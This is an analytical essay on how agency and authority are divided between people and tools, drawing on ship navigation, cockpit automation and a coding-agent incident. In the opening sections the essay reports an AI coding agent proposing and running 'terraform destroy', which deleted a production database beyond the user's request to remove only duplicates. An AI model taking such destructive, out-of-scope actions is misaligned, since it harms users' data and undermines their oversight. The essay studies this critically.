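# Where agency sits in tightly coupled human and AI systems

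## What it means to ask where agency sits

In many kinds of skilled work, people and machines depend on one another so closely that neither could do the job alone. Examples include a ship's crew with its charts and instruments, pilots with an autopilot, and programmers with an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Asking where agency sits in such a system means asking who or what chose the goal, who or what chose how to reach it, and who could have prevented the result. It also raises the question of when the power to decide passes to the more capable part of the system without anyone handing it over.

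One evening in February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he recounts that he had left this file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to build a second copy of everything, and he cancelled the run when he saw the long list of new resources. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across, and he did not notice when the agent unpacked it over the new one. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes whatever the state file lists, because this would be cleaner and simpler than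 its earlier method. That looked logical to him, and he let it run. Because the state file now described the live course platform, the command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon needed a day to restore a copy that it still held.

Published accounts differ on who decided to delete the database. According to the summary of an interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev approved the command, but in the interview itself he says that he saw it and did not stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* states that the command "was allowed to run", without naming anyone who allowed it. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so by his blog's account he assented only by not interrupting. Agents more often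 stop and ask before they act, but Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that developers who read an agent's code carefully often approve such requests with little scrutiny.

### Agency, cause, feeling and blame

Philosophers use "agency" in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, anything that brings about a change in something else has agency, so agency is virtually everywhere. In the narrow sense, agency is the performance of intentional actions. The standard theory adds that the actor's desires, beliefs and intentions must cause the action in the right way. Under that theory, we would have to settle whether a program has mental states before we could say whether it has agency.

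Agency here means choosing goals and acting to achieve them. This definition is narrower than causation and leaves open whether an agent needs mental states. A thermostat does not qualify because someone else chose the temperature. Whether a group of people and tools can itself be an agent is a separate dispute. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers on human-computer interaction, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) similarly distinguish agency, the intentional starting of action towards a goal, from control, the means of carrying it out. They note that researchers often blur the two.

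Causing an outcome is not enough for agency, since the swapped state file was a cause of the deletion but selected nothing. People's judgments of who caused a harm also seem to depend on something other than who set the goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants short stories in which a person and an AI system together bring about the hacking of bank accounts, and asked for ratings from 0 to 100. When the person specified both the goal (money) and the means (hacking), participants rated the person as more of a cause than the system, 82 against 62. When the person set the goal but the system chose the means, they rated the system as more of a cause, about 80 against 51. Letting the system choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. In the story where the person specified both, participants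 also blamed the person far more than the system (87 against 47), yet they did not rate the harm as any less likely without the person than without the system. These ratings are opinions about invented cases, so they are evidence of how people talk about agency but do not establish who had it.

Feeling in control is also a poor guide to where agency sits. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a dot across a screen into a box. In half of the trials, the program silently ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the box. When the dot took 400 or 700 milliseconds to respond, students reported more control in those trials than in the others. At 100 milliseconds, there was no difference. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, cite evidence that people who see an AI system as more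 of an agent feel less agency themselves, even when their actual control has not changed.

A person's feeling of agency can differ from their own later judgment about whether they caused an outcome. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, measured the feeling indirectly, by how short the interval between an action and its effect seemed to the person. Participants who gave a computer an instruction showed no feeling of agency for the final outcome. When asked afterwards, they judged that they had caused it if the instruction was specific and the outcome was meaningful.

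A person can also be answerable for something he or she barely controlled. Grigorev publicly took the blame for the loss and did not fault the agent, which settles who answers for it but not how much control he had. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) warn in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that scientists who do research with AI systems may sign off on work they have no real means of checking.

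### The parts of a decision

"Who decided?" treats a decision as a single thing. It has at least six parts: framing the problem, setting the goal, fixing the criterion of success, choosing the next step, deciding when to stop and accepting the result. Most of this list comes from Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, who uses the term "cognitive governance" for the way a person and an AI system divide these functions. Ru keeps governance apart from execution, that is, from who performs each operation. (Framing has a place of its own in Ru's scheme, as a change in what the person takes the problem to be, but Ru adds that a system which supplies the frame can gain influence over everything else.)

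People can delegate governance and execution separately. A person can leave the searching, drafting and calculating to a machine and still determine the question, the standard of evidence and the conclusion. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) mentions a research project at Anthropic that comes close to this extreme, in which AI agents designed every experiment and people's only substantive contribution was to set the direction.

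The opposite case, in which a machine gains steering power without doing more of the work, is easier to miss. It happens when the person begins to accept the machine's criteria or its advice on when to stop. Imagine an editor who asks a program to comment on each finished draft. At first she checks the comments against her own list of what the piece must achieve. A year later she revises until the program returns no more comments. The program does the same task as before, but it now sets the criterion and the stopping point. Counting her requests would not reveal this change, and she still sends the piece to print. Ru argues that, in human oversight generally, the person who makes the final click does not necessarily govern.

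Divided in this way, the database case looks less like one decision with one owner.

| Part of the decision | In the database case |
|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Grigorev saw duplicates to clear away; the agent's message recast the clearing as a job for Terraform |
| Setting the goal | Grigorev: delete the duplicates and nothing else |
| Fixing the criterion | Grigorev: the live platform stays untouched; the agent's message added simplicity |
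| Choosing the next step | The agent |
| Deciding when to stop | Grigorev could interrupt and did not |
| Accepting the result | Grigorev, who checked the platform and found it down |

Ru's paper is a theoretical proposal with no new data. Ru says the framework would have to shrink or change if researchers could not reliably tell its dimensions apart, or if the dimensions predicted nothing beyond what the task, the person's ability and the amount of AI use already predict. Measuring governance is also laborious because it requires evidence of who set the goals and criteria, who started the checking and who kept the final judgment. A count of interactions cannot replace any of this evidence.

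### Coupling, authority and drift

A component is any person, instrument or program that takes part in the task. Components are tightly coupled when they depend on each other's output from moment to moment, so that removing one changes how the others work. A coding agent is itself an example. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes how a model proposes an action, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. The same study follows an operator without software training who used such an agent to build a healthcare platform. She could not have built the platform alone, and she could not realistically have checked it by reading all its code, so the study examines where her control lay.

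The unit of analysis is whatever an explanation treats as one system. For the lost database, it could be the agent alone, Grigorev and the agent, or both of them with Terraform and its state file. Zheng and colleagues decide whether a person or a whole team counts as one actor based on the purpose of the analysis. Edwin Hutchins, whose approach is called distributed cognition, took whole navigation teams and their tools as the unit. The choice affects the verdict. If the analysis leaves out the state file, the agent's command looks merely reckless, but if it includes the file, the problem is a representation (anything that carries information the task uses) that no longer matched what Grigorev believed it listed.

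Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, such as Grigorev's right over every command on his account. Effective authority is the power to settle the decision in practice, whoever holds the formal right. An assistant who shows a manager only two of ten job applications has a good deal of effective authority. Approval can therefore be real or ceremonial. Zheng and colleagues consider it real only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks and actually override the recommendation.

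A handover is an explicit transfer of authority that both sides acknowledge, as when a nurse going off shift names the patients she is passing on and her replacement confirms. Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" more broadly, to describe the gradual delegation of work, review and decisions to AI agents, whether or not anyone acknowledges it.

Authority drift is a change in who holds effective authority while formal authority stays where it was. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026), on AI in care, reports that people in peer support described overly confident software suggestions as subtly shifting responsibility away from the supporter, who still formally decided. These descriptions are evidence of how the change felt, but they don't establish whether the supporters' decisions changed.

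Permissions that outlast their purpose cause a problem related to drift. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) places 44 of 695 incidents in a category where permissions or decisions that users had delegated for one purpose gradually spread to other activities. Formal authority is unclear in such cases because nobody withdrew the old permission. Drift in the strict sense can occur without any permission, through deference alone, which means accepting another component's output without an independent check.

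### Three tests

Three questions help to locate agency in a particular case.

1. Where did the goal come from?
2. Whose output, if it had been different, would have changed the result?
3. Who could in practice have stopped or redirected the system?

The answers differ in the database case. The goal came from Grigorev, who wanted the duplicates removed and the platform left alone. The agent supplied the method that caused the damage.

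The second question brings in more components. The database would probably have survived if the agent had proposed to keep deleting resources one at a time, or if Grigorev had objected. If the newer state file had been in place, the same command should have removed only duplicates. The output of all three components mattered, and one of them is a file, so this test finds influence but cannot by itself find agency. It is more useful for ruling components out. Earlier in the project, the agent had recommended a separate setup for the new website, and Grigorev overruled it to save five to ten dollars a month. The agent's advice did not change that decision, and Grigorev plainly had effective authority over it.

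On the third question, Grigorev had the means to stop the command, as he had shown by cancelling one earlier that evening. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists a practical ability to refuse as only one of the things a reviewer needs, along with adequate information, competence, and time. Grigorev teaches Terraform and could have interrupted, but he did not know that the state file had changed. People can also redirect an agent well before the critical moment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers used advance instructions and joint planning, as well as monitoring the work and reviewing it afterwards, though several felt that they had little control over how the agent operated. Rootly's interview records that Grigorev had told the agent in advance not to touch production, but this did not protect the database.

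None of the tests shows whether Grigorev agreed with the agent or deferred to it. If he weighed the proposal and would have refused a bad one, he made the decision, though on false information. If he would have let any plausible message pass, the agent's output determined the result. What happened that night fits both possibilities, and nobody can rerun it with a different message to find out which is true.

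Experimenters can vary a machine's advice and count how often people follow it when it is wrong, but their participants usually have little at stake. Researchers who watch crews at work see experts with real responsibilities, but only in a handful of settings and without control over what varies. Accident investigators reconstruct in detail who could have acted, mostly in cases that ended badly. The logs of AI agents cover many ordinary sessions, but an approval looks the same whether or not the person had a view of their own. Formal models define "influence" exactly under stated assumptions, and philosophical argument can clarify what would count as an agent, but neither can establish how often people defer to machines in practice.

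## Observation of ship navigation teams

Grigorev gave his own account of the lost database after the event, whereas the navigation crews that Edwin Hutchins studied were recorded, in word and action, as they worked. Hutchins came to the subject by chance in November 1980, while aboard a US Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam plant. He spent his last hours there on the navigation bridge, partly to get some fresh air. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, but he recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) that it was the navigation team that really caught his attention.

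By 1984 Hutchins was a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, free to choose his own project and well placed to get aboard ships. He was also an experienced racing-yacht navigator. Over the following years he went to sea on several Navy ships, as he describes in *Navigating US Navy Ships*.

Hutchins used a method called cognitive ethnography. The researcher spends long periods with people at their normal work, learns enough of the trade to follow it, and records what they say and do. He then uses the recordings to trace how each piece of information gets from one person or instrument to the next, and what form it takes on the way. Hutchins set out to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking was spread across the team.

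Hutchins (2007) later generalized from this experience in *Enaction, imagination, and insight*, arguing that researchers should not fix the unit of analysis in advance, because a boundary drawn around one person sometimes cuts through the interactions that explain the result. But a study with a wide boundary can explain how a ship's position gets onto a chart without identifying who is in charge of the ship, so it may not settle the question of agency.

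### From a landmark to a pencil line

When a large naval vessel enters or leaves harbour, the navigation calculations can become too much for one person, so a team takes over. Charles Bazerman describes the routine in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book. The ship is a helicopter carrier that Hutchins gives the pseudonym USS Palau. Up to ten people fix its position, usually every three minutes, in what Hutchins calls the fix cycle.

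A bearing taker stands on each side of the ship with a sight that shows him a landmark and a compass scale together. On a signal over the intercom, the two men sight three landmarks that the team has already picked. They report aloud each landmark's bearing, or direction from the ship, as a three-digit number. A misreading is hard for anyone else to notice because only the bearing taker is looking at the scale.

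The recorder, on the bridge, writes each number in a log and repeats it aloud, so people nearby can hear when a number makes no sense for its landmark.

The plotter sets the bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, lays the arm across the landmark on the chart and draws a pencil line along it. The ship must be somewhere on that line. Two lines cross at a point and give a position, but they would also cross if one of them were wrong. The plotter adds a third line to reveal such errors, because three lines that do not meet at a single point form a triangle. Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, explains that a small triangle means the information is good and a large one means there is a problem somewhere in the chain. The plotter is the first to see the triangle, but he cannot tell from it which bearing is wrong.

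Meanwhile, another team member measures the depth of water under the ship, and from time to time the team compares the visual fix with radar and other readings. The navigator and an assistant supervise this work and interpret the chart and the log, so they can notice a position that does not fit the earlier ones. The officer directing the ship receives the result and can compare it with the view from the windows.

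The team then estimates where the ship will be at the next fix, picks three landmarks whose lines will cross there at steep angles, and begins again. The three-minute interval between fixes makes speed very easy to calculate, because the distance covered in hundreds of yards equals the speed in knots. A ship that has moved 1,000 yards between fixes is making 10 knots.

### How the team catches its own errors

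People made mistakes at every stage of this routine. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report "surprisingly high rates of error" aboard the ships they studied. The teams found and corrected virtually all of the mistakes themselves, so someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected how many there had been.

They identify four things a person needs in order to catch someone else's error: access to the faulty action or some sign of it, enough knowledge of the job to expect something different, attention, and a perspective from which the error is visible.

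Novice sailors on the navigation team start with the simplest job, taking readings, and move on to recording and plotting. Each bearing passes through these jobs in the same order, so the people who receive it have usually done the job of the person who sent it. When the plotter sees a strange line, he can often guess how the bearing taker went wrong, because he has probably made the same mistake. Seifert and Hutchins found no sign that anyone had planned this overlap.

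In one example of a diagnosis, the ship was directly west of the harbour entrance at noon, and someone asked a trainee how much farther west they should go if they were to be back by 1600. He measured how far the ship could sail in an hour and marked off four of these lengths from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw at once that the ship would not be back in time if it went on to that mark. The right method is to subtract the time needed to return from the present position and spend half of the remaining time going west. If the harbour were one hour away, three hours would remain, and the ship could go west for an hour and a half. The trainee had solved a more familiar distance problem, and the experienced sailor recognised which one because he knew the usual methods.

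Attention and perspective are less dependable. A bearing taker often reads the number off his scale without thinking of it as a direction, so he misses errors that he is able to recognise. The plotter has to treat the number as a direction and therefore catches them later. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving bearing takers a display of the full circle to remind them which way they are looking, but they note that a bearing taker who knows what reading to expect may begin to see it on the scale.

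Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator whose only job is to watch for mistakes. This ensures that someone checks the overall result, but it leaves one fewer skilled person to do the work, and the evaluator may notice an error later than someone closer to it would. Heavy workloads are an even bigger problem, because people make more errors and have less time to watch each other.

In AcaWiki's summary of Hutchins's 1990 chapter *The technology of team navigation*, a team member's "horizon of observation" is the part of the team's work that they can see or hear. A wide horizon lets people step into each other's tasks. According to the summary, the real division of labour looked very little like the official one.

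Seifert and Hutchins claim that the teams caught virtually all their errors, but they give no counts, and their record could not include errors that neither the crew nor the researchers noticed. Their description of how people catch errors is therefore better supported than any estimate of how many they catch.

### Who computes and who decides

Much of the team's goal comes from outside. The ship has orders to reach port, and the team has to keep track of the ship's position on the way. Bazerman adds that naval regulations, standard training and the ship's own customs regulate what each person does. People who are not on board have therefore made many of the decisions about method, some of them long ago. Bruno Latour, another contributor to the *Review Symposium*, points out that even the landmarks were placed by engineers and map makers for use with the chart.

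Almost everyone in the team could have changed the result, since a different bearing gives a different line on the chart. But the team's checks give the bearing taker less power over the ship than his place in the chain suggests. If one bearing is bad, the lines will usually form a large triangle and the team will check again, so the ship need not leave its course. In narrow water, the officer also has good reason to judge by eye as well as by the fix, because a fix can take most of a minute to reach him, and a ship at 10 knots covers more than 300 yards in a minute.

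The navigation team's information supports the decisions of the conning officer, as Seifert and Hutchins put it. This officer is responsible for the ship's movement and has the "conn", the right to direct its steering and speed. The captain can give the conn to someone else. A bearing taker who sees danger can warn the bridge but cannot order a turn.

Working out the ship's position is therefore the joint work of several people, but one person decides where to steer. "Learning to navigate", a 1993 essay by Hutchins, describes achievements like fixing the position as joint ones, "not attributable to any individual". Latour goes further and says that it makes no sense for any sailor aboard to say "I compute". But it does make sense for one of them to say "I have the conn", and everyone on the bridge needs to know who that is.

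The written record is less clear about who did the work. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's case, readings are attributed to a role, and there is no explicit record of who carried out which task. When people swap jobs, only they know it. An investigator with the log and the chart could reconstruct where the ship had been and which post had supplied each bearing, but not always who had filled that post, which is one reason the recordings matter.

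### The breakdown on the Palau

*Cognition in the Wild* opens with an emergency aboard the Palau. The ship was entering San Diego harbour at about 10 knots, with a junior officer directing its movements under the navigator's supervision. The engineer reported over the intercom that he was losing steam pressure for no apparent reason. Soon afterwards he shut down a boiler and recommended dropping the anchor. The ship was moving too fast for that, so the crew had to keep it in the deep water of the channel until it slowed. Without steam they could not reverse the propeller, which was the only efficient way to slow the ship. Within a minute the ship also lost electrical power, and the rudder then moved only as fast as men at the stern could crank it.

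The captain asked the navigator, his most experienced ship-handler, to take the conn. The navigator agreed and announced to everyone in the pilothouse that he had it, and the quartermaster of the watch acknowledged this aloud. This full handover took a few seconds in the middle of a crisis, and afterwards no one could have doubted whose orders to follow.

The navigator had little power over the Palau. He could order the rudder to the right and then wait to see whether anything happened. For a time nobody aboard could have stopped the ship, whatever rights they held. About 25 minutes after the first report, and more than two miles farther on, the crew anchored the ship just outside the channel.

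The breakdown also disabled the main gyrocompass, which had given the bearing takers true bearings, measured from true north. The plotter had been able to put these straight onto the chart. Now the bearing takers could measure only relative bearings, the angle between the ship's heading and the landmark, and the team had to work out the rest from a magnetic compass. The rule, as Hutchins gives it, is

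TB = C + D + V + RB

TB is the true bearing, RB is the relative bearing, and C is the heading shown by the magnetic compass. D, the deviation, corrects for the ship's magnetism. It changes with the ship's heading, and the crew looks it up on a card posted near the compass. V, the variation, is the difference between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world.

Suppose the compass shows 225 degrees, the variation is 14 and a landmark lies at a relative bearing of 241. Without deviation the sum is 480, and subtracting a full circle of 360 gives a true bearing of 120. If the deviation is 3, the correct answer is 123. Each sum is easy, but the team needed three for every fix. The relative bearing is also useful only if someone reads the compass at the same moment, because any turn of the ship between the two readings makes the answer wrong by the same amount.

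For 38 lines of position, the equivalent of about a dozen fixes, the crew tried one version after another of the sum and left out D each time. Leaving out three degrees shifts a line by about 105 yards for every nautical mile between the ship and the landmark. Because each line swings around its own landmark, the three generally stop meeting at a point, and the plotter was getting triangles that he called monstrous. (There is an exception. If the ship and the three landmarks happen to lie on one circle, an error shared by all three bearings moves the crossing point along the circle and leaves no triangle at all. A small triangle is good evidence of a correct position, but it is not proof.)

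Hutchins's video shows how the plotter found the missing term. He laid the arm of the hoey along one line and nudged it clockwise, then did the same with a second line. Each change would have made the triangle smaller. He said the third bearing, 120, aloud, picked up the hoey to set it, drew a sharp breath and put it down. He went to the deviation card and came back saying "add three to everything". A colleague asked whether this was because they were now taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, it was because of their southwest heading. He redrew the three lines and got a small triangle.

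Hutchins remarks that every navigator knows about deviation. The team members shared this knowledge and could see and hear each other, but their omission of deviation still went uncorrected for 38 lines. Overlapping knowledge helps a team catch one person's slip, but it gives much less protection when everyone leaves out the same thing. Here, the crew could tell from the large triangles only that something was wrong.

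### A division of labour that nobody designed

The team also had to settle who would do which part of the new sum. Its four terms can be added in 24 orders, and any of several people might do each step, so there were many ways to share the work, most of them clumsy. Someone with time to think would see that C, D and V add up to the ship's true heading, which is the same for all three landmarks as long as the ship holds its course. Finding the true heading once and then adding each relative bearing takes five additions per fix, compared with nine for working out every bearing from scratch.

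*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship's navigation team that had to do a calculation under time pressure. After "a rather chaotic search" through different ways of doing it and of sharing the work, the team settled on a stable arrangement. In hindsight, the arrangement looked like something a good designer might have produced. Hutchins argues that conscious thought accounts for some of the changes, but that the division of labour arose without reflection, as each person adjusted to what he took to be the immediate demands of his own task.

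It is easy to imagine how this could happen. A recorder who is waiting for the next bearing might add two numbers that he already has in front of him. The plotter then receives a sum that is partly done, and he stops doing that part. The recorder notices that the plotter now expects the partial sum, so he has it ready next time. After a few rounds there is a division of labour, although each man has only tried to keep up. (These particular steps are invented.)

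Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did, meaning that the members were following the new pattern before any of them could have described it. This claim is about the order of events and does not require the team to have a mind of its own. It applies to how the members shared the work, but not to the missing deviation, which one man found while deliberately looking for the cause of the bad fixes.

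### Does the case show authority drift?

On the Palau, one officer passed authority over the ship to another with a spoken formula, while control of the calculation changed through many small adjustments that nobody announced. This change in control fits the definition of authority drift in one narrow respect. The team's supervisors kept the formal authority to say who should do what, but on Hutchins's account the arrangement that took hold mostly did not come from anyone's instructions. Even here the fit is imperfect, because each man settled a little of the arrangement and no particular person seems to have gained effective authority.

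The case does not support the idea that decisions about the ship's course moved in this way. The navigator gave the helm orders because the captain had asked him to, and the helmsman carried them out as far as the rudder allowed. No machine gained influence either. The gyrocompass stopped working and people took over the part of the calculation that it had made unnecessary, which is the opposite of a capable machine taking decisions away from a crew.

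The plotter used a result that the others could see on the chart to persuade them to accept "add three to everything", so their acceptance was not plain deference either. A colleague asked for the reason, guessed wrong and was corrected, and the next triangle then served as a test of the answer.

The case makes it more credible that a group can change how it controls its own work without deciding to, which is one premise of authority drift. This can happen even when members have fixed ranks and talk constantly, and they may understand the change only later. To show that authority had drifted towards a machine, a researcher would need to record officers' orders increasingly following an instrument, and would also need some reason to think the officers would have followed it if it had been wrong. Hutchins reports no such evidence from these bridges.

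### How much a few ships can show

The evidence comes from a small number of voyages. Seifert and Hutchins took notes aboard several ships, made extensive sound recordings on two and added video on one more. Hutchins happened to be on the bridge the one time the gyrocompass failed. No second crew faced the same breakdown with a better layout or a different system of ranks, so we cannot tell which features of the team produced the recovery. Another crew might have divided the work differently, or might never have found the missing term.

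Hutchins's experience as a navigator helped him understand what he saw, though it may also have inclined him to find good sense in what navigators do. His description has a little outside support from an anonymous commenter in *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a gCaptain forum discussion, who says it matches practice on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. The commenter adds that a second team elsewhere in the ship plots the position by radar at the same time. Hutchins's book mentions that team but takes the bridge team as its unit of analysis, and a study of both might find more ways of catching errors.

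Recordings also leave room for different explanations. Hutchins first analysed the discovery of the missing term in 1995 and later wrote that this analysis had failed to explain it. When he digitised the old videos for a new study, he concentrated on how the navigators used their bodies. He proposed that the plotter thought of a slightly larger number because of the small clockwise movements of his own hands. Hutchins labels the crucial steps of this explanation as speculation. The video shows that the plotter stopped mid-movement, but it cannot show what he was thinking.

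Button (1997), in a review, describes the book as an ethnography of navigation interlaced with a work of cognitive science. A reader can accept the ethnography's account of who said what and who drew which line while doubting that the team is a computer in any strict sense. The findings about authority depend only on the ethnography.

The setting is also unusual, because navy crews have ranks, rehearsed phrases and agreement on who is in command, and many workplaces have none of these. Bazerman does not think that military discipline explains everything, since teams on merchant ships and yachts navigate in much the same way. But a formula like "I have the conn" works because everyone present already recognises it, so handovers may be less clean where nobody has agreed on the words.

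Finally, ships have largely stopped using this routine. Hutchins made these recordings when navigators used paper charts. A bearing passed through several people before someone drew it as a line, and each had a chance to notice a mistake. A satellite receiver gives the bridge a position without those steps. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground while its officers were relying on such a position without properly checking it against an independent source.

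## Observation of cockpits and control rooms

Some instruments in airliner cockpits hide the work behind their results, as a ship's satellite receiver does, while much simpler ones work in plain view, like a protractor on a chart. Researchers have watched pilots use both kinds. Their studies, and similar ones in control rooms, let us ask whether a component gains effective authority when other people cannot easily see what it is doing.

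### A speed card and four markers

Designers shape an airliner's wing for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats and flaps, movable panels on the front and back edges of the wing that give it more lift. Each setting has a minimum speed, below which the aircraft comes too close to a stall, an abrupt loss of lift. The crew also cannot extend the panels too early, because the air puts a heavy load on them at high speed. The pilots therefore need to change the setting at the right speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight.

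Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, sets the approach speeds. His account is a simplified composite. He took the procedure from an airline's operations manual and drew on his training as a pilot and on more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit. No crew forgot to set the approach speeds on any of those flights.

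The crew prepares the speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do. One pilot flies while the other reads the aircraft's weight from a display and opens a booklet that has a card for about every 2,000 pounds. In Hutchins's example, the weight is 121,600 pounds and the nearest card is for 122,000. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128 knots.

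The pilot not flying puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of his airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128.

As the aircraft slows, the needle moves towards the first marker. The pilot flying calls for the next wing setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever. They only have to see that the needle is close to a marker and know which setting goes with it, without recalling the number 227 or even reading it off the dial.

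A fifth marker, coloured orange, shows the target speed for the final approach. The pilot who is not flying must call out any difference of more than five knots. Instead of subtracting one number from the other, he can look at the base of the marker, which is about ten knots wide. If the needle points to any part of it, the speed is close enough. Pilots discovered this use themselves. An engineer who had specified a similar dial for Boeing told Hutchins that the specification did not set the width of the base. On the drawings, it was just narrow enough never to hide more than one large tick on the scale.

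Psychologists commonly call such markers memory aids, but Hutchins objects to the term because the markers don't change the pilots' memories. They let a pilot judge whether the needle is close to a marker instead of remembering each speed, reading the scale and comparing two numbers. The dial stores the speeds, and Hutchins concludes that the markers are "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds". By memory he means creating a representation, keeping it and using it later to organise what the crew does. In that sense, a cockpit can remember without having a mind. Hutchins suspects that the pilots also remember the speeds in the ordinary way, but he could not tell how well or for how long.

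The same speeds appear on a card, on two dials and in the pilots' spoken words, so there are many chances to notice a slip. Before landing, each pilot compares his markers with his colleague's and with the card. But if someone had chosen the wrong card, all the markers would match it and still be wrong, much as every bearing on the Palau was wrong while the crew left out the deviation. To catch that mistake, a pilot would have to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight display a few inches above it, or notice that the speeds were odd for an aircraft of that size.

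### Who set the landing speed

The figure of 128 knots came from a table that the manufacturer and the airline had fixed long before the flight; no one in the cockpit worked it out. In fixing the table, they had already settled the trade-off between landing fast and landing slowly. A fast landing gives the pilots better control and enough energy to climb away if they abandon it, while a slow one needs less runway and does less damage if something goes wrong. The aircraft's weight then determined which card applied.

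The pilots had some choice, since they could land with the flaps at 28 degrees, for which the card gives 132 knots, instead of 40. Earlier in the approach, air traffic controllers may tell them how fast to fly. Otherwise, the pilots checked that they had used the table properly and flew at the speeds it gave.

A different reading on the weight display would have changed all the speeds, so the display influenced the landing. But neither the display nor the card chose a goal. If anything besides the crew has agency here, it is the people who wrote the table. The pilots defer to those people in the strict sense, because they cannot recalculate the table in flight. The airline decided openly that crews should use the table, and every pilot knows it, so this is not authority drift.

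Either pilot could also have objected at several points, with the evidence in front of him. This is partly because the tools are passive, so a marker at 152 stays there until somebody moves it.

### Automation that changes its own behaviour

The autoflight system, the set of computers that can steer an airliner and control its engines, works in modes. Each mode is a rule about what to control and how, such as holding a chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose. Pilots select modes, but the system also switches modes by itself under certain conditions. Mode awareness means knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next.

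In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a 1999 report to NASA, Hutchins explains how the same pilot action can have opposite effects in different flight modes. Suppose a controller asks the crew of a Boeing airliner to descend more quickly, and the pilot adds thrust. In a mode that keeps the aircraft on a sloping path, the extra thrust takes it down the slope faster, but in a mode that holds the speed by tilting the nose, it raises the nose and slows the descent.

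The pilot therefore has to know which mode is active, but this is not easy to tell from the cockpit displays. On some models, a light on the button means only that a mode is ready to start. Another display shows the active mode as an abbreviation such as "VNAV SPD". To find the system's target speeds and altitudes, the pilot has to check two pages on a separate computer. Very little shows whether the system will reach those targets by changing engine thrust or by pitching the nose up or down.

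Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where the aircraft does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998) bring together several years of their research on these surprises in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They talked to pilots and instructors, ran surveys, collected incidents and observed crews in simulators. Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

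Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, when it flew past the point where it should have started down or went through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they had less time to correct it, and in a few cases too little to avoid an accident.

According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise pilots when it acts without having just received an instruction, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. None of these conditions applies to the speed markers.

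The same two researchers examined the Airbus A320, an airliner with unusually independent automation. They first surveyed its pilots about their experiences of surprise, in work published in 1997, and then ran a full-mission simulation, in which pilots fly a complete flight in a realistic simulator. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, found that pilots still made errors about modes and were still surprised on this more advanced aircraft. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The researchers treat poor mode awareness as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines, not simply as a failing of pilots.

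They suggest that the system's greater autonomy and tighter coupling may have caused the late interventions. Those two properties also help explain the phrase in their title. The automation is powerful because it controls the flight path and the engines together, and independent because it can change what it is doing without a new command. But it falls short of agency in the sense used here, because the crew still supplies the destination and most of the targets. The automation determines how to reach them, and sometimes when to change method, so its independence is limited to execution.

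After an unexpected mode change, the automation's rules determine where the aircraft goes until the crew notices the change, although the captain still has the right to overrule them. This is closer to authority drift than anything Hutchins saw on the Palau, but it is usually brief and ends when a pilot notices and takes over. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing for pilots to learn was "when to click it off". Some airlines set a policy on a troublesome feature or chose not to use it. Crews and airlines that do this have kept control over how much the machine decides, and Woods and Sarter credit such adaptations with preventing most surprises from having serious results.

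### How well pilots can explain the surprises

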